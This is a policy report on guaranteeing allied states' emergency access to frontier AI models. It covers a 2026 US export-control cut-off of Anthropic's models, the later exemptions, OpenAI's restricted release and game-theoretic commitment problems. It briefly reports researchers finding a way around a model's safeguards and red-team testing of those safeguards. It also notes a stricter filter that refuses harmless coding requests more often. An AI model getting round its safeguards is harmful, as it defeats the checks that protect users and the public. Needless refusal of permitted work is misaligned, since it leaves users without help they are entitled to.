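# Guaranteeing emergency access to frontier AI for allied states and critical users

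## What is emergency access to frontier AI, and who would need it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Emergency access is the use of these models by governments and essential services when the ordinary supply has failed or does not reach them. A few companies, most of them American, run the models and sell access worldwide over the internet, and their governments have the legal power to stop them. Ministries, cyber-defence agencies and businesses in allied countries have built the models into their work. Whether anyone can credibly promise those users continued supply in a crisis is now a practical question of foreign policy.

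In September 2026, for example, Poland's national team for responding to computer attacks, CERT Polska, disclosed six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's internet routers. If a router's remote-login service was open to the internet, an attacker could combine two of the flaws to take full control without logging in. CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited* (2026) reports that attackers were doing this by 2 September at the latest. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* reports that a scan on 5 September found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices with the service exposed, though the scan did not test how many were vulnerable.

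The Polish team found the flaws with two American models, GPT-5.5-cyber and GPT-5.6-sol, which it accessed through an OpenAI programme for government agencies. In an isolated laboratory of MikroTik machines, the models compared software versions, analysed binary code and wrote scripts to confirm suspected flaws. Researchers chose where to look, checked every result on a real system and discarded the false ones. CERT Polska says these steps were among the most laborious in the project. If OpenAI's service had stopped halfway through, the team would still have had its experts and laboratory, but its warning would have come later, while attackers were already using the flaws. CERT Polska does not estimate the length of that delay.

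### The parties and the two kinds of arrangement

OpenAI is the provider in this case, the company that runs the model. Elsewhere the term also covers the company that runs the data centre. The United States is the producer state, the government with legal power over the provider. Poland is a dependent state because it relies on models or compute under foreign control. Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. CERT Polska is a critical user, a body whose loss of access would endanger life, security or essential services. A hospital or a grid operator could be another.

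*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) counts only the United States and China as producer states and treats every other country as dependent to some degree. Good research does not free a country from dependence, and the paper's example is the United Kingdom. DeepMind began there, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, now owns it, and its most capable models are American products. Britain's supercomputer Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws about 25 to 35 times as much.

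A dependent state can seek a standing arrangement, which sets the terms of access in advance, has no end date or a distant one, and lets the user invoke it when a stated condition arises. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend something similar, modelled on security of supply in energy and defence, with published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. A temporary arrangement grants access for a limited time during one emergency, at the grantor's discretion. The American government used such discretion in late June 2026, when it let Anthropic, the maker of Claude, supply some "trusted" American firms with a model the government had blocked two weeks earlier, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). A programme like the one CERT Polska uses gives good access in ordinary times, but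 it is a standing arrangement only if its terms still bind the provider when supply runs short or a government objects.

### Where the supply can fail

Using an AI model requires chips, a data centre to house them, the model's weights, and usually a hosted service that connects the user to all three.

Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Governments restrict access to chips through export controls, laws that require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign persons. The United States has tightened its controls on China since October 2022. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, a US framework of January 2025 would have sorted all countries into three tiers, with eighteen close allies at the top and other allies, who objected,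 in the middle, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May. Losing the supply of new chips affects a state slowly, because the chips it has already installed keep working.

The concentration is plainest in data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share below 5% and finds no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Ownership is similarly concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined share of the United States and China at about 90%, but only for the compute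 behind frontier systems.

AI developers often don't own the machines their models run on. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A government with a guarantee of access from a developer may therefore need another from the developer's cloud provider. Countries that build their own AI often still rely on foreign partners. In an index of national AI projects that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70% have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

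Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can perform inference, which means running the model to answer requests. Developers of the strongest American models keep their weights private, while developers of open-weight models publish theirs so that others can run the models. A state with a copy on its own machines could keep using the model after a dispute with the provider, but providers have reasons not to supply one. Leicht points out in *Cut Off*, a May 2026 essay on the growing scarcity of frontier access, that weights in a poorly secured foreign data centre are at risk of theft.

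Most of the world therefore has only hosted access, meaning it uses the model over the internet while the provider keeps the weights. The provider can cut off access at once by closing an account or withdrawing a model, and the producer state can order it to do so. All fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States or China, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, so changing supplier seldom takes a user out of reach of those two governments.

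### Four emergencies, four promises

A user in trouble sees much the same thing whatever the cause, a service that does not answer. The remedy depends on the cause.

| Emergency | What has gone wrong | Promise that would help | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political cut-off | The producer state orders the provider to stop | To refrain from such orders, or to exempt certain users | Producer state |
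| Shortage of capacity | Demand exceeds the compute on hand | A reserved share of compute, or priority over other customers | Provider and data-centre owner |
| Technical or physical failure | A fault, a power cut or an attack stops the service | A working duplicate somewhere else | Provider, perhaps jointly with a rival |
| New threat that only a restricted model can meet | The user never had the model it now needs | Rapid admission on known conditions | Provider, with the producer state's consent |

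Political cut-off became a reality in June 2026, when an American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from customers worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that such a withdrawal differs from an ordinary supplier failure because the provider is obeying the law and cannot repair the fault. A company's guarantee offers little protection in this case unless its government backs it. Cut-offs may also have motives other than security. Leicht expects American administrations to use control over access as leverage in unrelated disputes, much as they have threatened to withhold intelligence to break deadlocks in trade talks.

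Users can lose access through a shortage, without a hostile decision by anyone. Ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing to supply to one more customer, but every additional request to a frontier model occupies chips that could serve somebody else. Leicht argues that this makes access close to zero-sum. Chips are scarce enough that the cost of renting Nvidia's H100s on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to SemiAnalysis figures in the Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. A November 2026 survey by the firm Futurum, reported by the analyst Nick Patience, found that 62% of companies using Claude had seen work slowed or blocked by usage limits in the previous thirty days, against 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. For most of them this was presumably a nuisance, but it becomes an emergency when a critical user's needs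 jump at the same moment as everyone else's, as they might after the disclosure of a serious flaw in common software. Giving that user priority slows service for others, so the provider has to decide beforehand whose service to slow.

A supplier acting in good faith can still suffer a technical fault. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's chatbot Grok all failed within about half an hour of one another. OpenAI attributed its trouble to a routing error, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, according to the International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. None of the companies published a common cause. Cursor, a coding tool that draws on several providers' models, also went down, which suggests that contracts with two suppliers offer less protection than they appear to. War can disrupt service for longer. Phillips-Robins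 and colleagues note that Iran's military publicly threatened AI sites in the Gulf, including OpenAI's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and cite an estimate that the price of war insurance there rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. A guarantee against such losses requires spare machines in another place, with the model already running on them.

A restricted model raises a different problem, because the user never had access that could be restored. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them, and limited it to vetted organisations under Project Glasswing. The initial partners were mostly large American companies. CERT-In, India's national cyber-security agency, gained access only months later, as The Indian Express reported in *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access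 to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. Even then it kept its trials small, because officials did not want to expose sensitive data to a model on servers outside their control. Indian ministers had been urging banks since April to prepare for attacks using such models. A useful guarantee for a country in that position would settle vetting and data handling before the threat appears, so that gaining access takes hours.

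### How much depends on it

The best evidence of reliance comes from cyber defence. NATO's communications agency has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published in November 2026. The national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland also have access to OpenAI's cyber models, as does ENISA, the European Union's cyber-security agency. Ukraine's digital ministry uses a related tool to protect civilian infrastructure. ENISA and CERT-EU, the security team for the Union's own institutions, used frontier models from OpenAI and others to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine.

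OpenAI is describing its own customers, and its "up to" figure is a peak. Heavy use also does not mean that users would be helpless without access. *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, in Yeni Şafak, reports that the head of NATO's agency, Dylan Browne, said the alliance would study its usage to "evaluate competing solutions", so NATO evidently does not regard itself as tied to one supplier. The argument for giving hospitals, banks and power grids emergency access rests more on the attacks they face than on frontier models they already run. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the national-security exposure as a future one, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, but they expect it to grow as the models become more capable.

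Some doubt that frontier models matter much. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that businesses with rising AI bills found in 2026 that they did not need the most advanced models for most tasks, and many moved some work to cheap open-weight models from China. The same seems true of much of cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski say that sorting through logs, writing detection rules, ranking patches and reviewing code can be done without a frontier model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, adds that preoccupation with the frontier can draw attention away from basic measures such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing. A government with a fixed budget should probably fund those measures before it pays for guaranteed access to frontier AI.

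Leicht disagrees about the models. He argues that defenders compete with attackers, so an adequate model loses to a better one. He observes that last year's capabilities get cheaper but this year's best get more expensive. His case is strongest where a new model can do what its predecessor could not. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites an Anthropic test on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in which Mythos Preview produced working attacks 181 times in several hundred attempts, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 only twice. This was a single test, and it measured attack rather than repair. An agency that patches promptly may never notice the difference between the models, but one hunting for unknown flaws before an enemy finds them would notice it immediately. Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not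 parity", which applies to both kinds of agency.

A guarantee of emergency access could be much narrower than a promise to keep every allied user on the newest model, because it would only have to cover the minority of tasks where the best model succeeds and the one before it fails. That should take less compute, but it is politically harder, since a producer state has good reason to hold back a model that finds flaws no other model can find.

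## How was access cut off and restored in 2026?

In June 2026 the American government blocked foreign access to a model of this kind, three days after Anthropic released it. The worldwide shutdown that followed lasted less than three weeks. According to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*, the order was probably the first use of export controls against particular AI models rather than the chips that run them. The order shows how a producer state behaves when it has the power to cut off access and a reason to use it.

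### Project Glasswing before the cut-off

Until June, Anthropic chose who could use its strongest cyber model, Mythos Preview. It supplied the model through Project Glasswing, which began in early April with roughly 50 organisations. Within two months they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries, once each had met its security requirements. It had prepared the expansion over several weeks with its partners and the US government. Ten days after the announcement, the government blocked foreign access.

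The foreign participants were the sort of critical users that an emergency guarantee would cover. They included health-care, communications, power and water organisations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, lists the newcomers' locations as Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight European countries, all friendly to the United States. Anthropic also offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

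On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Before the launch, Anthropic and testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards.

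### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to supply either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department relied on export-control powers whose reach lawyers dispute. That evening, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick had given no specifics about the danger.

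According to Rasser (2026), *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive passed their report to the Treasury Secretary.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that officials had first asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Priyandita, *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic mentioned no such request in its statement and attributed the order to a misunderstanding. Rasser describes a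 24-hour scramble, so the company may have had a day's warning at most, while its customers had none.

Although the letter concerned foreigners, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night, including Americans. The company says the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A hosted service can usually tell which country a request comes from, so a provider can block a country fairly easily, but nationality is much harder to check. An Indian engineer in Chicago and her American colleague may use the model from the same office through the same company account, yet under the "deemed export" rule, supplying the model to her counts as an export even though she is in the United States. To obey the letter and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to establish every user's citizenship before answering another request.

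*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported within hours that all of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. It is unclear whether Glasswing partners could still fall back on April's Mythos Preview, because Anthropic described every other model as unaffected but did not name that one.

Anthropic complied but objected that the government had recalled a product over a narrow weakness of a kind found in every developer's safeguards. It argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop all new frontier releases. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

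The government also had reasons to act. Anthropic had argued in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly, and one security researcher whom Kahn quotes thought the company had simply persuaded Washington. A large and technically competent company had warned officials about a model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. If the warning had been right, taking a week to check it would have prolonged the exposure. Rasser accepts that the technical case may have been sound, but objects that the government had no trusted procedure for testing the claim and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. This is a serious defect for dependent states, because a government with only one remedy will use it on small problems as well as large ones.

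### What allied users lost

The European Union lost access to Mythos within days of Anthropic's offer. Foreign organisations in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5, and foreign businesses lost access to Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but gives no example. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, made the most specific complaint. It sued the government on 23 June and told the court that losing Fable 5 was making its business less viable.

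The immediate damage was probably small. Both models were three days old, too new for a hospital or a ministry to have built much on them, and the previous generation still worked. The shutdown also took the models away from any attacker who was using them. Cutting off a model that had been in service for a year would probably do more damage, and the letter of 12 June did not depend on the models being new.

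Allied governments lost confidence in the supply. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the episode showed how Europe or Canada could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position" (Newsday, 2026).

### The "trusted partners" talks at Evian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in the French resort of Evian-les-Bains three days after the order. At the opening dinner on Monday 15 June, representatives of several countries suggested to Lutnick that "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, be given access to the most advanced American models. Diplomats appealed to American interests, arguing that allies with better models would build better defences against China. One source told reporters that if Washington did not want China to catch up, it should set up trusted partners to exchange innovations (The National, 2026).

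European leaders made the same request in public. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted the technology to be available to all countries. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said it was good that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He asked for a smooth relationship between governments on security and cyber-security. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that it was in both Europe's and America's interest for Europeans to use the best models, and praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Macron and von der Leyen thus accepted that Washington might restrict dangerous models, but wanted Europe to have access to them.

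The G7 leaders left without an agreement. Their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on AI, which contains no access scheme. In it, they ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks, ask a group of cyber experts to share information "as appropriate", and encourage their cyber-security agencies to talk to one another. They were much more specific about oil, urging importing countries to build reserves in line with the International Energy Agency's 90-day requirement. They also called on all countries, in the passage on energy and other commodities, to avoid arbitrary export restrictions.

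After the summit, Macron said he expected progress on access within weeks (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with allies and remained committed to addressing the security concerns. A list of trusted partners appeared nine days after the summit, but every organisation on it was American.

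### The exemption of 26 June

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and he dropped the licence requirement for the organisations named in an annex to the letter. The annex named more than 100 organisations, all in the United States, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed blocked.

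The new letter removed the practical difficulty that had shut the models down for Americans. It exempted the foreign employees of every listed organisation and of Anthropic itself, so Anthropic no longer had to establish anybody's nationality and only had to check whether a customer was on the list. But a provider that can check a list can also cut off foreign organisations alone, so the government could now keep allies out with little disruption to domestic users, which had been impossible under the first letter.

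The exemption also gave its holders little protection. According to Axios, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

One reported reason for caution about foreigners was American officials' concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China. Semafor reports that they apparently meant a telecommunications company in South Korea, which has a defence treaty with the United States. If the report is right, the officials judged the company by its connections and did not treat its country's alliance as sufficient. That is a reasonable way to protect a dangerous model, but it means that a guarantee to a state may not cover every critical user there.

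### The return of service and what Anthropic agreed to

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services the next day, and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible.

The end of the controls removed the legal obstacle to sharing Mythos 5 but did not settle who could use it. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the approved American organisations had the model back and that it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, domestic and international. It gave no date for their access. Anthropic was still working out with Washington which foreign hospitals and grid operators it could serve.

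The company had made one technical change, a stricter safety filter that also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, examined the new safeguards and the old ones, which were in place when the department issued its order. According to Anthropic, they found both sets extraordinarily strong.

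Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and lend them technical staff for the tests.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant ways around its safeguards, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide substantial compute for government testing.
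- It will work with the government and its competitors on a common, voluntary security standard.

Bove reports that Lutnick presented the outcome as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Only the company took on obligations. In its post, Anthropic lists no government commitments in return on notice, the grounds for a future order or foreign users, though it does call for binding rules that would give cyber defenders certainty about their access. A dependent state might benefit indirectly, because officials who have tested a model before release are less likely to be surprised by it afterwards. But testing also gives those officials a regular opportunity to object before anyone abroad has the model.

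### OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still down, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved partners. Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch.

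OpenAI agreed, and the next day it opened GPT-5.6, including its strongest version, Sol, to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). All were based in the United States, though their overseas staff could also use the model, according to eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". It called the limit a short-term step towards broader release.

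*GPT-5.6 will see a wider release this week* reported that the Commerce Department approved a public launch after further testing by CAISI. OpenAI scheduled the launch for Thursday 9 July, according to Holmberg (2026) in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. The thirteen-day limit was short for a product, but thirteen days can be a long time in an emergency. CERT Polska, which later relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, could not have had access to the model during those days.

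No law compelled OpenAI, so an ally would have had little to contest. The government issued no order and revoked no licence, and no existing customer lost a service. A guarantee that only forbids a producer state from interrupting supply would not have covered this case.

### A list without published criteria

In July the administration went further and began deciding which companies and other organisations could use new frontier models, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to CNBC (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then Anthropic had chosen the users of its own models through Glasswing, and OpenAI had done so through a similar programme called Daybreak. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. That denial is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's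 approval of GPT-5.6 a week earlier, unless the official meant only formal licences.

By September the arrangement had become known as the "trusted partner" programme, and its members got the most advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the hottest tickets in corporate America and reported that the rules were unclear to everyone outside the administration. The secrecy has some justification, since published criteria would help a hostile organisation pass as a friendly one. But a critical user that does not know the conditions cannot prepare to meet them, and a government whose hospitals are refused cannot show that the refusal was a mistake. The standing arrangement that dependent states want requires a condition that someone other than the grantor can check.

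Cooperating with Washington in other areas did not win allies access to the models. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, while Washington was still restricting their access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases.

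The companies meanwhile settled on releasing models in two tiers. When Anthropic upgraded its models on 1 September, it made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cyber-security and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Ordinary users abroad therefore have a nearly current model, but an allied cyber agency that wants the version with fewer safeguards must pass the vetting.

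### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain had the strongest claim to special treatment. Its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and the risk of misuse, and had helped test Fable 5 before the June launch. In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose report was republished by Business Standard. Bloomberg had already reported that Anthropic had not shared the latest Mythos with the institute and had not explained why.

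The administration wanted to be sure that American models were secure before partners received them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes another reason: "Because they're American companies." The security argument has some force, because an unreleased model with weak safeguards is a tempting target and each additional tester is another place from which it could leak. The order of testing makes less sense in terms of expertise, because the British institute was to wait for CAISI, which by Rasser's account has roughly 30 staff and funding of about a tenth of what the British institute spends.

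British officials played the request down and stressed that the two governments were working closely together. A government learns from early tests what attackers may soon be able to do and which of its own systems need attention first, although testing a model before release isn't the same as using it in an emergency. Chatham House had warned in July that shutting out foreign safety institutes would weaken the shared evidence that governments need in a global crisis.

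On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed itself and that American developers could again give the institute early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), so the Telegraph is the only source for the reversal. As reported, the reversal restored an earlier practice but added nothing to prevent another request.

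The administration has since turned to the companies' own controls. On 3 December its AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have signed an accord with the government. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones the White House announced concerns access for allies.

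| Episode | Who decided | Notice | Who was exempt | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 withdrawn | Commerce Department, by order; Anthropic extended the shutdown to all users | None for customers; officials say they first asked Anthropic to act | Nobody | 12 June to 1 July | A stricter safety filter, Anthropic's commitments and the lifting of controls on 30 June |
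| Mythos 5 withdrawn | The same | The same | From 26 June, over 100 American organisations and their foreign staff | Two weeks for those organisations; no published end date for foreign partners | Exemption letter of 26 June, then the lifting of controls; foreign partners still awaited coordination with Washington |
| GPT-5.6 limited to a preview | Two White House offices asked; OpenAI agreed | OpenAI knew before launch; the public learned a day ahead | Around 20 companies based in the United States, with their overseas staff | 26 June to 9 July | More testing by CAISI and Commerce Department approval |
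| New models withheld from Britain's AI Security Institute | Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic | Unpublished; the press reported it on 25 September | No exemption reported | Start date unpublished; reportedly over by 11 October | A reported reversal, with no public explanation |

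## Why is a promise of access hard to believe?

Suppose the American government promised the allies it cut off in June that it would never do so again. The promise would be easy to make, and both sides would gain if allies believed it, because their ministries would buy American models with less hesitation. But even if the government were sincere when it made the promise, a ministry deciding whether to rebuild its cyber defence around such a model would have to ask what the government would do when breaking the promise served its interests better than keeping it. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise is worth making now but its maker will later have reason to break it, and others know this.

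Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, applied the idea to why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is that two states may both prefer a deal to fighting and still fail to make one, because one of them would have reason to break it and no authority above them can enforce it. For example, a state whose military strength is about to grow would gladly promise its neighbour not to exploit that strength next year. In Fearon's model, it can even concede everything in dispute this year, and the neighbour may still prefer to fight now. The model assumes that the two states know each other's aims perfectly and that those aims never change, so better information would not help them.

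Similarly, a producer state gains power over an ally as the ally's hospitals and ministries come to depend on the producer's models. An ally that foresees this is unlikely to fight, but it may adopt less of the technology than would be best for both countries, or spend heavily on a weaker substitute.

### Plans that change once others rely on them

Economists have studied the same problem between governments and their own citizens. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can choose the best available action at every moment and still do worse than one that follows a fixed rule. For example, once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it. But if a government cancelled patents each time for this reason, people would stop spending money on inventions.

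An ally that adopts a foreign model is in the same position as an inventor who relies on a promise of patent protection. The producer state gains by promising steady supply before the ally adopts. Afterwards, the ally has retrained its staff and rewritten its software, and in a crisis the producer state may have a better use for the chips at home. Kydland and Prescott stress that even a policymaker who weighs the whole future correctly can go wrong, because people based their earlier decisions on what they expected him to do now, and nothing makes him count that effect. They argue that governments end up with needless inflation for the same reason. Unemployment falls only when prices rise faster than people expect, and people learn to expect higher inflation from a government that tries to surprise them, so the country gets the inflation without the jobs. A producer state may likewise lose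 business abroad by keeping the power to cut allies off, even in years when it never uses it.

Another of their examples concerns a threat to withhold help. A government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but people build there because they expect it to pay for dams and levees once the houses stand. A producer state would have similar trouble reserving emergency access for allies that had signed an agreement and accepted its conditions. If hospitals in a friendly country that had not signed came under attack, the producer state would probably relent and grant temporary access. Other allies would then see less reason to sign.

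### Power at the hub

A promise not to use a power matters only if whoever makes it has that power. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains where such power comes from. Large networks tend to develop hubs, points with far more connections than the rest. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and domestic institutions that let it give the hub's owner orders. It can then collect information from what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect).

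Their two cases turned out differently because one of them lacked such institutions. The United States and its allies could monitor the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers and exclude others from it, as long as they agreed with one another. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institution for ordering companies to shut other countries out.

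Before June 2026, hosted AI looked more like the internet. American companies were the hubs, and no one had tested whether Washington could make them turn foreigners away. The export-control order showed that, for practical purposes, it could. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the order as a chokepoint closing, with a handful of products and the clouds that serve them as the hub. Allies are in a weaker position here than in banking because none of them has legal authority over OpenAI or Anthropic, so Washington does not need their agreement to restrict access.

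Other scholars of international relations, among them Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expect interdependence to restrain powerful states too, because networks have many hubs and each side depends on the other. American AI companies do earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, and withdrawing a model costs them money. But the government gave its order anyway. Mutual dependence gives a government a reason to keep its promise, but that reason may not be strong enough.

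### When a promise needs no enforcer

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a condition for this. Let G be what a government gains, once, by breaking its word. Let L be what it loses every year afterwards, as allies move contracts elsewhere, build their own systems and cooperate less. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the government places on next year compared with this one. The losses start next year and never stop, so the government values them today at dL + d²L + d³L and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d) times L. It keeps its promise if

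G ≤ d/(1 − d) × L

Suppose the loss L is 2 and the gain G is 10, both invented figures in arbitrary units. A patient government, with d at 0.9, multiplies L by 9, so it compares a gain of 10 with a loss of 18 and keeps its promise. An impatient one, with d at 0.7, multiplies L by about 2.3, so it compares 10 with 4.7 and breaks its promise. If a crisis raises G to 25, the patient government breaks its promise too. It would need a d of at least 0.93 to keep the promise in the crisis, against 0.83 in an ordinary year. An ally can therefore watch a government keep a promise for a decade and learn little about what it would do in an emergency.

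The condition also assumes that allies react to every breach and never forgive. The table relaxes both assumptions. For the promise to hold, the government would have to forfeit at least the sum in the last column immediately if it broke its word.

| Situation | G | d | Value of future losses | Promise kept? | Forfeit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year, patient government | 10 | 0.9 | 18 | Yes | None |
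| Ordinary year, impatient government | 10 | 0.7 | 4.7 | No | 5.3 |
| Crisis, patient government | 25 | 0.9 | 18 | No | 7 |
| Ordinary year, patient government, allies forgive after five years | 10 | 0.9 | 7.4 | No | 2.6 |
| Ordinary year, patient government, allies excuse half of all breaches | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | No | 1 |

It is realistic to assume that allies will forgive an AI cutoff, because those without a comparable supplier come back when service is restored. CERT Polska was using American models to look for router flaws within three months of the June shutdown. Returning was sensible, but it also suggests that the yearly loss from cutting off access may not last long.

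Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. No amount of patience helps them keep the peace, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Losing access to an AI model will not usually destroy a state, but the worse the emergency, the less an abandoned ally may be able to do about it later.

### Why AI access is a harder case

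The formula treats G and L as independent, but the same emergency can change both. When demand jumps everywhere at once, G rises because capacity is worth most at home just as allies ask for it. L also falls for the provider, because a company with a queue of customers loses little when one of them leaves.

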